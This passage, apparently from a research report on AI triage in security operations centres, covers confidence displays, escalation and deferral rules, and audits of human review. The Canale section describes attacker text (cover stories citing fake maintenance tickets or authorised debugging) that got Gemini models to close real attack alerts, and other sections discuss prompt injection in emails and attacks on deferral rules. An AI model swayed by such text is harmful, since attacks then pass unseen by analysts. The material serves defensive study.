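| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 0.56 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | no significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 65% | 0.32 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | no significant change |

None of the confidence displays made people more accurate. Marking confidence on each word made them agree with the AI more often, and marking it on each step made them check outside sources less. The researchers suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Skipping those sources would be dangerous in a SOC, where an outside source may be the only evidence the attacker didn't write.

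The model's uncertainty estimates were often overconfident when it was wrong, so better estimates might have produced better results. But a SOC under attack can't rely on having good estimates.

The closest study to a SOC is by Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students triaged simulated alerts using four displays:

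| Display | Correct | Time per alert | Workload rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

A confidence bar on its own did worst. But each person judged only four alerts per display, and no group worked without a display, so the study can't show whether the bar was better than no display at all. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, so it's hard to tell whether the better displays helped people catch errors or just made them more likely to accept correct advice.

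### What to show when the score may be wrong

None of these experiments involved an attacker, so the design of a display for a SOC under attack has to rest partly on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. The most useful information to include seems to be whether data is missing, whether the input is unfamiliar, whether there are signs of tampering, and under what conditions the score was validated. One objection is that analysts have no time for more information.

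Time alone isn't a strong objection to having analysts read all four items on flagged alerts. If each item took ten seconds, this would take 2.4 of the example SOC's 80 analyst hours a day. Doing the same for closed alerts would take 109 hours a day, more than the analysts have.

A stronger objection is that extra information may make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer. After also seeing an explanation, they were right 48.8% of the time but felt more confident. Slides published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, recommend showing cues about trust only when someone's trust needs correcting. By that standard, each item should appear only when it gives the analyst a reason to act differently.

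A notice of missing data passes this test most easily. A line such as "No login records from this laptop since 02:10" shows the analyst what to check next, and may reveal that an intruder has switched off the logging. It can also save time, since analysts in the university SOC filled gaps in the AI's evidence by hand on 12 of 108 tickets. Listing every gap could clutter the display, because almost every investigation leaves some source unsearched, so the display should list only gaps that could change the verdict. It should also give the number of searches that returned nothing, since analysts can mistake an empty result for evidence of safety.

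A warning about unfamiliar input is harder to get right. ModernBERT's errors on path traversal show why analysts need one, since its low scores didn't indicate that the attacks were new to the model. But software may also fail to detect unfamiliar input. Averaging the scores from all the training runs didn't fix the problem, and Kisielewicz and colleagues found that escalating the alerts that models disagreed on never caught significantly more attacks.

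Harmless activity can be unfamiliar too. In the same study, Jev gave 92% of the harmless requests in an older, artificial dataset a score above 50%. If a warning appeared on 5% of the example SOC's harmless closures, checking them all would take 489 reviews a day, nearly five times its spare capacity. The SOC could therefore show the warning on alerts that analysts already have open, but its analysts could not open every unfamiliar alert.

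Signs of tampering should be rare, so showing them takes little of analysts' time. These signs include text in an email that addresses an AI system, or a gap in a server's logs just before the alert. Some warnings will be false, for instance when an employee forwards an article about prompt injection. A green "no tampering found" label on every other alert would be more dangerous, because filters miss many attacks and the label would reassure analysts about the ones they miss.

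When there are signs of tampering, the display should replace the score with a warning. An analyst who sees "12% (possible tampering)" can still rely on the number, which the attacker may have manipulated. "No reliable score: this email contains instructions to an AI" is just as quick to read and leaves the analyst to judge the evidence.

A confidence score that works for one kind of alert may fail for another, so analysts need to know how it was tested. A note might read, "Tested in August on 2,000 reported emails, none written to fool an AI". Printing this note beside every alert would waste space, because it would rarely change and analysts would soon stop reading it. They could instead learn the test conditions once, as participants in the Microsoft trial learned the agent's accuracy figures, and see a reminder only when an alert falls outside those conditions, such as a cloud login scored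 by a model tested only on email.

Analysts can read this item quickly, but the SOC must do a lot of testing to support it. Messoudi and Mansar chose thresholds with a statistical test on labeled examples from each task. To be 90% confident by that test that fewer than 1% of a group of alerts are attacks, a SOC must check 230 of them and find no attacks. Their method exceeded the intended risk in 7.8% of cases, compared with roughly half for simpler methods. But the guarantee covers only alerts like the ones tested, and it no longer holds when the vendor updates the model or an attacker changes tactics.

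The next person to handle a ticket may never see what the confidence display showed. Analysts in the university SOC deleted the AI's stated uncertainty from 26 of the 108 tickets before filing them. A SOC can avoid this by storing the stated uncertainty in a separate field of the ticket, which takes analysts no extra time.

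## Escalation rules: which alerts must reach a person

A confidence display helps only with alerts that someone opens. The example SOC's AI closes about 9,781 alerts a day. Its analysts have time to check 101 of them, and escalation rules determine which ones they see.

An AI abstains when it gives no verdict, and it defers when it leaves the decision to a person. It can abstain without deferring if the software closes every alert that has no verdict, because then no person decides. Escalation is broader than deferral because it also covers alerts where the AI has given a verdict that a person must still check.

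### Learning to defer

In selective prediction, a model answers the cases it is surest about and skips the rest. The designer can cap the share of cases it skips or set a fixed penalty for each skip. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a skip, the model should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For example, if the penalty for sending an alert to review is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the AI should handle the alert itself only when it is at least 90% sure.

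A fixed cost assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption. Their method, learning to defer, trains the model to minimize the errors of the whole system:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

For each case, s is 1 if the model defers to a person and 0 if it answers. This method provably reduces to selective prediction when the person's loss is the same on every case. The two differ when, for example, a model is bad at spotting melanoma without pigment but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The simplest version of the method sets two thresholds on the model's score and sends cases that fall between them to the person.

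Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best possible rule when all errors count equally:

defer if P(person is right | this case) ≥ P(model is right | this case)

In a SOC, some errors do more harm than others. Suppose an email has a 3% chance of being malicious, and the analyst performs like the Microsoft trial's control group, which caught 83% of the planted misses and wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless emails. If the AI closes the email, it is wrong 3% of the time. The analyst would be wrong about 34% of the time, so under a rule that compares only error rates, the AI would never defer. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is 3 if the AI closes the email and about 0.85 if it defers, before counting the analyst's time. The email should then go to the analyst, who is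 much less accurate overall but catches most attacks.

### Limited reviewers and hostile inputs

That calculation would send analysts far more alerts than they could read. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to assign fraud alerts within analysts' capacity. One model estimates the chance of fraud, another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, and a solver assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors within each analyst's capacity. This cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. However, the study used simulated teams of nine analysts and did not include fraudsters who adapted to the system.

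Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag favor joint training because a simple model can then focus on the cases people are bad at. But such a model does worst on the cases it is trained to hand over, and it has to judge them itself when people are unavailable, as they are when an attacker floods the queue. For a SOC, it seems safer to train the AI to perform as well as possible on every alert and to set the deferral rule separately.

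Later work models human reviewers more realistically. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for the harm from cases waiting in a queue, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with the amount of work they have done that day. But most deferral rules are still learned from past data, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out, and attackers can change their methods after training.

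Attackers can also target the deferral rule itself. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images so that a standard system sent them to its weakest expert. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. A system they trained to resist such attacks was 64.8% accurate under attack, but only 67.0% accurate without one. Their attacks changed where a case went without affecting the expert's answer. Someone who writes a phishing email can influence both, and would want the alert sent to an AI that will close it without a person reading it.

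### Escalating only the uncertain alerts

The usual rule sends an alert to a person when the AI's confidence is low. If the AI's mistakes are accidental and its confidence scores are reasonably calibrated, most mistakes will be among its least confident verdicts, so reviewing those first catches the most errors per hour. A SOC can also fit the rule to its staffing by adjusting the confidence threshold.

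The argument fails when an attacker causes the mistakes, because the attacker wants the AI to be confidently wrong. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this in a simulated 200-person company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. An attacking program added text to fields that a real intruder could write to, such as a command line or the stated reason for using emergency access. It received only the triage model's verdict and could try again.

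| Triage model | Attacks closed with no added text | Other attacks closed after repeated attempts | Same, if closing required 90% confidence and a risk score below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 56% (up to eight attempts) | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% (up to four attempts) | 8% |

The stricter rule roughly halved the attacker's success but didn't stop it. The Gemini 4 figures are uncertain because 8% is only two attacks out of 24.

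The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a program name worded as if engineers had authorized a debugging session, or a reason that cited a maintenance ticket. Plain instructions like "classify as benign" almost never worked. Most of the attacker's attempts made the model call the case malicious, so a real attacker would risk discovery while searching for a story that worked.

A confidence rule can also fail without an attacker. Canale fine-tuned a small model whose output gave 90% confidence for every answer, so a 90% threshold blocked none of its closures. Escalating low-confidence alerts still makes sense, but closing an alert should require more than high confidence.

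### Five other grounds for escalation

| Escalate when | How an attacker can avoid it | Main cost to the SOC |
|---|---|---|
| The attack would do serious harm if real | Make the activity look like a minor type of alert | Some serious alert types are mostly noise |
| The affected system is valuable | Start on an ordinary laptop | Someone must keep the inventory accurate |
| Evidence is missing | Leave plausible evidence in the expected place | Many harmless alerts also lack records |
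| Independent detectors disagree | Mislead all of them, or stay out of sight of all but one | Every detector adds false alarms |
| The input addresses the AI | Write a cover story instead | Low, because such text is rare |

The SOC can apply the rules on harm and system value before the AI reads anything. Canale tested a related design, in which alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9, and some rare and severe signals, went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The score measured how much suspicious evidence had accumulated around a person or machine, so this wasn't quite a test of either rule. In three two-day simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those went to analysts automatically. Gemini 4 triaged the other 25 and missed none, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

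On three new simulations, it lost four of 23. The whole system also found only 17% of attacks of kinds its rules hadn't been tuned for, and no escalation rule can help with an attack that raises no alert. Much of the good result came from better detection before alerts reached the model. In one simulation, Gemini 4 let through 37% of all attacks with alerts from a simpler detection system and 67% with alerts from a better one. The experiment supports limiting in advance what the AI may close, but it doesn't show how well this would work in a real SOC.

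Missing evidence is a good warning sign, but it is too common in harmless cases to trigger escalation on its own. Across the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that found no records. So did 937 correct dismissals, about 18% of the harmless cases. At that rate, escalating every empty investigation would send about 1,800 harmless alerts a day to the example SOC's analysts. It makes more sense for the AI to search again first, and to escalate when a log that should exist is missing. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) gives the example of a network log that never arrived. Without it, the AI cannot determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server.

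Using disagreement between the designs to decide what to escalate has a similar problem. Escalating every alert that at least one of the five designs escalated would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with 134 for the best single design. But it would also have sent a person 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1,400 a day in the example SOC. The five designs used the same model and logs, so a false statement in a log could mislead all of them.

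Detectors are more useful when they use different evidence. Canale's attacker targeted one alert from each of seven attacks in the complete system and got Gemini 4 to close two of them. Both of those attacks still reached analysts because each had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. A simple version of the disagreement rule would therefore stop the AI from closing an alert while another one about the same person or machine is open.

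### Automatic closure under attack

The strongest case for automatic closure is that analysts add little when they review benign verdicts they have already seen, as the Microsoft trial found. Many alerts would also get no review otherwise. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated. Antipov cites 63% from Vectra AI, and Prophet Security's survey found 28%. All three companies sell products that deal with alerts, but even the lowest figure is large. An AI that reads these alerts and catches most of the attacks among them is better than no review.

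Some vendors want a SOC in which only validated threats reach analysts, a goal Elastic's Mike Nichols describes in SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026).

The weakness is that when an attacker deceives the model, no analyst reads the alert. When Canale let a model close alerts on its own verdict, without the limits described above, between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found disappeared from the analysts' queue. No attacker had yet adapted to the model.

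When the AI wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the error also persists because nobody corrects it. The product may learn from a false alarm, since an analyst overrules it. An AI that checks how the SOC handled similar alerts could even count its own mistake as evidence that the next alert is harmless.

A SOC can require positive evidence of harmlessness before it closes an alert the AI calls benign, and send the rest to a person. The evidence should come from a source that outsiders can't write to, such as a change calendar that lists the activity. This reverses the usual behavior of AI agents, which gather less evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, the ReAct design averaged 0.92 searches that returned something before it dismissed an alert and 1.24 before it escalated one. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses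 the 3CX attack to argue that an AI agent's evidence should pass tests before the agent closes an alert.

Antipov suggests treating closing an alert and ending an investigation as separate steps. Finding that one alert is false doesn't show that the events connected to it are harmless. The software could keep closed alerts linked to the user and machine involved, and reopen them if another alert appears there within a week, for example. This adds no work for analysts until a second alert appears, but it can't catch an attack that sets off only one.

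The example SOC can't review every closed alert about a valuable system either. If 5% of the AI's closures concerned such systems, that would be 489 a day, and analysts have time for only 101 more reviews. If 15% of those 489 lacked independent evidence and analysts reviewed only those, that would take about 73 reviews and leave 28 for random audits. These percentages are guesses, and a SOC would have to measure its own.

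### Attacker-written text may raise priority but never lower it

To apply this rule, the software would score each alert twice, once with all the evidence and once without the fields an outsider can write, and keep the more suspicious score:

priority = max(score from all evidence, score from trusted evidence)

The attacker's text then cannot push the priority below what the trusted evidence supports. At the roughly one cent per call that Canale paid for Gemini 4, scoring all 10,000 alerts a second time would cost about $100 a day.

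The rule works well for an administrator's network scan, because the defender's own records can show that the scan was planned. It works badly for email, because outsiders can write most of the evidence and the rest is rarely enough to show that a message is harmless. Applied strictly, the rule would keep almost every reported email open.

In a more workable version, the AI can use the attacker's text to decide where to look, but not as evidence. If a log entry cites a maintenance ticket, the AI looks it up in the ticket system and lowers the alert's urgency only if the ticket exists and matches the person, machine and time. This would defeat an invented ticket number, but not an intruder who can create tickets or finds a real one that fits. For emails with nothing to look up, the SOC has to accept some risk or pay for human review.

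### An unfinished analysis counts as unresolved

The AI may refuse to analyze a file, run out of time, read only part of a log or return an answer that the software can't interpret. None of these failures shows that the alert is harmless, so the alert should stay open with the status "unresolved". That status doesn't mean "malicious" either, and shouldn't by itself lead the system to block anything.

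Sending every alert that gets an unusable answer straight to analysts could take up a lot of their time. Canale's fine-tuned models gave unusable answers on about 2% of alerts, which would be 200 a day in the example SOC. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite gave no unusable answers on the same alerts, so the extra workload depends heavily on the model. The software should first retry with a different model or an ordinary scanning tool, and pass the alert to a person if that also fails. Alerts about valuable systems should go to a person without waiting for the retries.

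### When attackers trigger the rules on purpose

Attackers can exploit these rules to use up analysts' time. For example, they could send 400 emails that each address the AI, or 400 files that make it stop.

Attackers could use these rules to flood a SOC with alerts, but they can already do that with ordinary false alarms, and the software can often group 400 similar messages. Under these rules, an attacker whose file stops the analysis gains only a delay.

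The objection does show that a rule against closing an alert shouldn't also move it to the front of the queue. The example SOC could give unresolved alerts a fixed share of its spare reviews, perhaps 40 a day, and rank them by the value of the affected system, leaving the rest to wait. Waiting does little harm for emails, because the system can keep them out of employees' inboxes and, in a flood, most of the delayed messages are the attacker's own. It is more dangerous for a suspicious login, because the intruder may already be inside.

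Attackers can also use the rules against someone else. For example, they could enter wrong passwords for the finance director's account until the system disables it. Text or events that an outsider can create should therefore be able to trigger a review, but should not be enough to trigger a disruptive action.

### Closing an alert, isolating a machine and disabling an account

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Who notices | What undoing it leaves behind |
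|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | The attack continues | Often nobody | Any data already stolen |
| Isolate a machine | A service stops | Its users, usually within minutes | Lost work or sales |
| Disable an account | A person can't work, possibly someone needed to stop the attack | That person, at the next login | Lost working time |

Closing an alert is the easiest of these actions to reverse in the software, but a wrong closure is often the hardest error to discover. Wrongly isolating a machine quickly draws complaints, and the harm depends mainly on which machine it is. An employee whose laptop is cut off loses some hours of work, whereas cutting off a payment server stops sales.

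Canale simulated triage with and without the AI acting by itself. In the first version, the AI isolated whatever it judged malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed what it judged benign and sent the rest to a person. In the second, a person reviewed every alert.

| | AI acts automatically | Person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to contain | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
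| Human reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

Two of the AI's 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer responding to an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this to 1.3 of 14 daily actions, so about one in eleven was still wrong.

The automatic version was much faster but contained about half as many attacks, probably in large part because it closed alerts about real attacks. A SOC could keep the fast containment and drop the automatic closure. Canale didn't test that combination, which would require many more than six human reviews a day.

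Whether an AI needs a person's approval should depend on the action it plans to take as well as its verdict on the alert. It could isolate an ordinary laptop without approval but ask an engineer before acting on a server that many people depend on. It could also sign a user out and lock the account until an analyst calls them. If the analyst doesn't call by the deadline, the case should go to someone more senior and the account should stay locked. If the lock expired automatically, an attacker could regain access by keeping the analysts busy.

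### What products and guidance require

Products differ in what they let the AI do alone. Microsoft's phishing agent closes benign alerts and leaves malicious ones for a person. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) announces an agent that automatically contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts when its confidence is high. Both products depend on the AI's judgment, which an attacker may be able to influence.

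*Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit* (Smith, 2026) describes a more restricted product. The triage agent from Gravwell, a security data company, can run only certain queries, can't reach the public internet during triage and can't delete anything under any settings. Many of its other limits are instructions in the prompt. David Fritz, Gravwell's vice president of research, told Smith that a model given such an instruction "can choose to ignore that". Canale's triage models were also instructed to treat every field as untrusted data, and the cover stories still worked. Escalation rules should therefore run in software outside the model.

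Guidance mostly leaves the SOC to decide which alerts must reach a person. OWASP's 2025 advice is to automate low-risk approvals and rank the rest by risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which alerts a person must see, even for the few triage tools it may cover.

### The rules applied to five alerts

The third column shows what happens if the AI may act whenever it is at least 90% confident.

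| Alert | AI's verdict | Confidence rule alone | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own scanner probes its network | Benign, 96% | Close | Close, because the change calendar lists the scan |
| An email says it is part of a security exercise | Benign, 98% | Close | Send to an analyst, because the security team's calendar lists no exercise |
| A downloaded file makes the AI stop its analysis | None | Depends on the software's default | Quarantine the file, try another tool, then send to an analyst |
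| A payroll clerk's account logs in from a new country and starts forwarding mail to an outside address | Malicious, 93% | Disable the account | Sign the user out and lock the account until an analyst phones the clerk |
| A backup server connects to an unknown address | Malicious, 97% | Isolate the server | Block that address and have an engineer decide within minutes whether to isolate the server |

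The combined rules can still go wrong. An intruder who controls the scanner could disguise an attack as a scheduled scan, so the AI should also check that the scan covers only the usual machines. The clerk may only be traveling, and would then lose an hour's work. If the backup server is also sending data to a second address that nobody has noticed, the theft continues until the engineer isolates the server.

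## Testing whether the review works

A SOC can follow all of these escalation rules and still not know whether its analysts catch the AI's mistakes. The override rate, the share of AI verdicts that analysts change, doesn't measure this because it includes both the wrong verdicts they correct and the right ones they change by mistake.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each review the same 1,000 AI verdicts, of which 100 are wrong.

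| AI's verdict | Team A overrides | Team B overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (100) | 80 | 10 |
| Right (900) | 20 | 90 |

Both teams override 10% of the verdicts. Team A corrects 80% of the wrong verdicts and overturns 2% of the right ones, so 40 errors remain. Team B overrides 10% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones, as it would if it picked verdicts to override at random. That leaves 180 errors, 80 more than with no review.

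A SOC therefore needs both rates, and should count a correction only if it comes early enough to change the outcome. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that agreement alone reveals little. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their combined accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

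Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. In one intensive care setting, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In one group of outpatient clinics, doctors overrode a smaller share of warnings about kidney function (78.2%), but reviewers judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. These audits don't cover warnings that doctors followed but should have overridden.

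Reviewers can also catch fewer of an AI's errors without overall accuracy falling. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photos and the specifications. The extra detail raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but cut overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Total accuracy rose by about two points (not a statistically significant change), so a manager who tracked only accuracy might have called the more detailed display an improvement.

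The harm came when the two assessments agreed. Showing both then cut corrective overrides from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the experiment was designed so that the AI was equally likely to be right whether or not they agreed. Both assessments came from the same model, so an analyst who sees "email text: benign" and "attachment: benign" from one assistant may be reassured in the same way.

If analysts record their own judgment before they see the AI's, a SOC can measure the AI's influence more directly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two such measures: how often people keep a correct first judgment when the AI is wrong, and how often they drop a wrong one when the AI is right. So far, few studies using measures like these have involved professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies that met its standard, and 20 of them used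 novices.

All these measures require knowing which verdicts were wrong, and a SOC usually doesn't know that. It can plant cases with known answers or reinvestigate a sample of real ones.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have tested screeners with planted cases for decades. With threat image projection (TIP), an X-ray machine occasionally inserts a pre-recorded picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If they miss a fictional threat, a message appears. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

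*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these scores. It covers 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Higher TIP scores were associated with finding the real items in these tests, with nearly 50% better odds for a score one standard deviation higher.

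But the scores on planted images overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted images, so a screener who catches 90% of the planted images should not expect to catch 90% of real threats.

Comparing individuals also takes many plants. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first impression, but for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 plants on average.

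Reviewers' scores are less reliable when the planted threats are easy to catch. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) covers 333 cabin baggage screeners who caught nearly all the planted threats. Their scores on odd and even days correlated only weakly (0.33), even with seven months of data. With a harder set of images for checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month. Half of the planted bags in that set were harmless, so the airport could also measure false alarms.

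Screeners can learn to recognize planted images by their flaws rather than by the threats they show. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners judged that 34% of a sample of planted images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that screeners detected threats more easily when the threats lined up poorly with the rest of the bag, but it estimates that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

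Familiarity with the images may matter more. Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but the data can't show whether the screeners got better at finding threats or just learned to recognize the images.

### Do plants improve detection?

Planted cases might also help people find real targets by making targets seem less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who searched for a letter among similar ones. The students got feedback after trials with known targets, which were scattered among the ordinary trials. In one experiment, the known targets raised detection of the other targets from 68% to 76% without significantly increasing false alarms.

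However, the benefit didn't spread to other targets. When students searched for two letters but only one was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other. If the same holds for triage, planting only fake invoices will make a SOC's analysts better at spotting fake invoices but not other attacks.

Feedback can also backfire. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people who learned the result of every decision became more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. In a simulated breast-screening task, by contrast, exaggerated feedback about misses made people report too many targets. A SOC should probably tell analysts how they did on planted cases, but not congratulate them on each routine closure.

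### Planted cases in a SOC

A SOC can build a planted case from the records of an old attack by changing the names and times and attaching a benign verdict with a plausible explanation, much as Bono did in the Microsoft trial. The SOC also needs harmless cases with correct verdicts to measure how often analysts overturn those. Analysts should know that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones.

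Suppose analysts catch 40 of 50 planted attacks. The estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11, or 11 points

The true rate on cases like these is therefore probably between 69% and 91%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 250 plants. Fifty plants are also too few to rank ten analysts, since each saw only five. At three plants a day split among the ten, each analyst would need most of a year to reach the 100 that gave a rough comparison at the airport.

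Making a plant convincing is harder than it is with an X-ray image, because an analyst can look for supporting evidence in other systems. A planted login that appears in the alert but not in the login server's own records gives itself away. Analysts also talk to each other. If they recognize a share r of the plants, and catch a share c of the rest, the measured catch rate is:

measured rate = r + (1 − r) × c

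If the true catch rate is 54% and analysts recognize 30% of the plants, the SOC would measure a catch rate of 68%. It can estimate r, the share of plants recognized, by letting analysts mark alerts they suspect are plants, as long as they still have to investigate them.

That last condition is essential, because analysts could dismiss a real attack as a test. In the example SOC, three planted attacks a day among the spare reviews of closed alerts would outnumber the real missed attacks found there by about 300 to one, so an analyst who found an attack could reasonably assume it was planted. The SOC should reveal a planted attack only after the analyst has decided what to do, and just before any action that would disrupt the business.

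The opposite mistake is also possible. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that the item they flagged was not a planted image. An analyst told "this was not a test" could likewise relax when they should investigate further.

Planted cases also have to stay out of the AI's records, because an AI that learns from invented attacks could get worse at judging real ones.

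### Random audits of closed alerts

Planted cases show how well analysts catch the attacks that the SOC thought to plant. To learn how many real attacks the AI is closing, the SOC has to check real closures. The example SOC's 101 spare reviews a day have only about a 1% chance of including the missed attack.

Most audits will find nothing, but a clean result still puts a limit on the miss rate. If a share p of closures are missed attacks, the chance that n random audits include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

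(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After one clean day, the example SOC can conclude only that less than about 3% of its closures are missed attacks, which could still mean 290 a day. After 30 clean days, the limit is 0.1%, or about ten a day. Getting it down to two a day would take 145 clean days. At the true rate of one missed attack a day, auditors would have a 78% chance of coming across at least one by then. (If they find exactly one, the upper bound is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n.)

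The rule assumes that auditors recognize every missed attack they open. If they recognize only a share c, the bound becomes 3/(c × n). With the Microsoft trial's figures, the bound is 3.6/n for people who judge without the AI's verdict and 5.6/n for people who see it. If auditors read only the AI's summary, and the summary leaves out the one suspicious login, c could be close to zero. Even a thousand audits that found no missed attacks would then be very weak evidence that the AI misses few.

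Auditors therefore need the original emails and logs, plus a source the attacker couldn't write to, and they shouldn't see the AI's verdict. Medical audits come close to this. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), a researcher used patients' records to judge 300 overrides, a physician checked each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. Auditors also benefit from hindsight, since a closure that looked fine at the time may look suspicious if the same account copies a customer database a few days later. However, waiting gives an intruder more time, so a SOC might audit some closures the same day and others a week later.

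### What sampling by risk gains

A SOC can find missed attacks faster by auditing the closures most likely to contain them. Suppose 1,000 of the example SOC's daily closures are based mainly on text an outsider could write, and this group contains the missed attack 60% of the time.

| Daily audits | Chance of including the missed attack | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 101 at random | 1.0% | 97 days |
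| 80 from the risky group, 21 from the rest | 4.9% | 20 days |
| 101 from the risky group | 6.1% | 17 days |

The mixed sample is nearly as fast as the last option and still covers the other closures. The SOC has to weight the results to get the right miss rate, because each miss found in the risky group stands for about 12 others, and each miss found elsewhere for about 400. The same caution applies to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), which audited 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode drug warnings most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate, but this doesn't show how well the other clinicians did.

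An attacker who works out which closures count as risky can try to keep the attack out of that group. Under the mixed sample, an attack among the other closures has a 0.24% chance of being audited, about a quarter of its chance under random sampling. This is a good reason to keep the exact sampling rules secret and change them occasionally.

### Attacking the AI and the analysts together

A SOC also needs to test how its AI and analysts together handle a skilled attacker, which plants and audits don't show. In this test, hired attackers, usually called a red team, design attacks against a copy of the AI and then run the successful ones through the real queue. Testing the AI and the analysts separately isn't enough, because analysts may do worse on the same attacks that fool the AI.

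Suppose a red team runs 40 attacks, and analysts stop all 28 that the AI flags. The AI closes the other 12. Escalation rules and audits bring six of those to an analyst, who recognizes four and stops three in time. Nine of the 40 attacks succeed. Six of those nine never reach an analyst, so this SOC would gain more from better escalation rules than from better training.

Airports use covert tests for similar reasons. Buser and colleagues say that TIP can't replace them, partly because TIP tests only the reading of X-ray images, while a covert test can also cover bag searches and pat-downs. Sales literature for the SOC market also includes advice on testing. A buyers' guide from Prophet Security recommends testing how well AI tools withstand attack, according to SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026).

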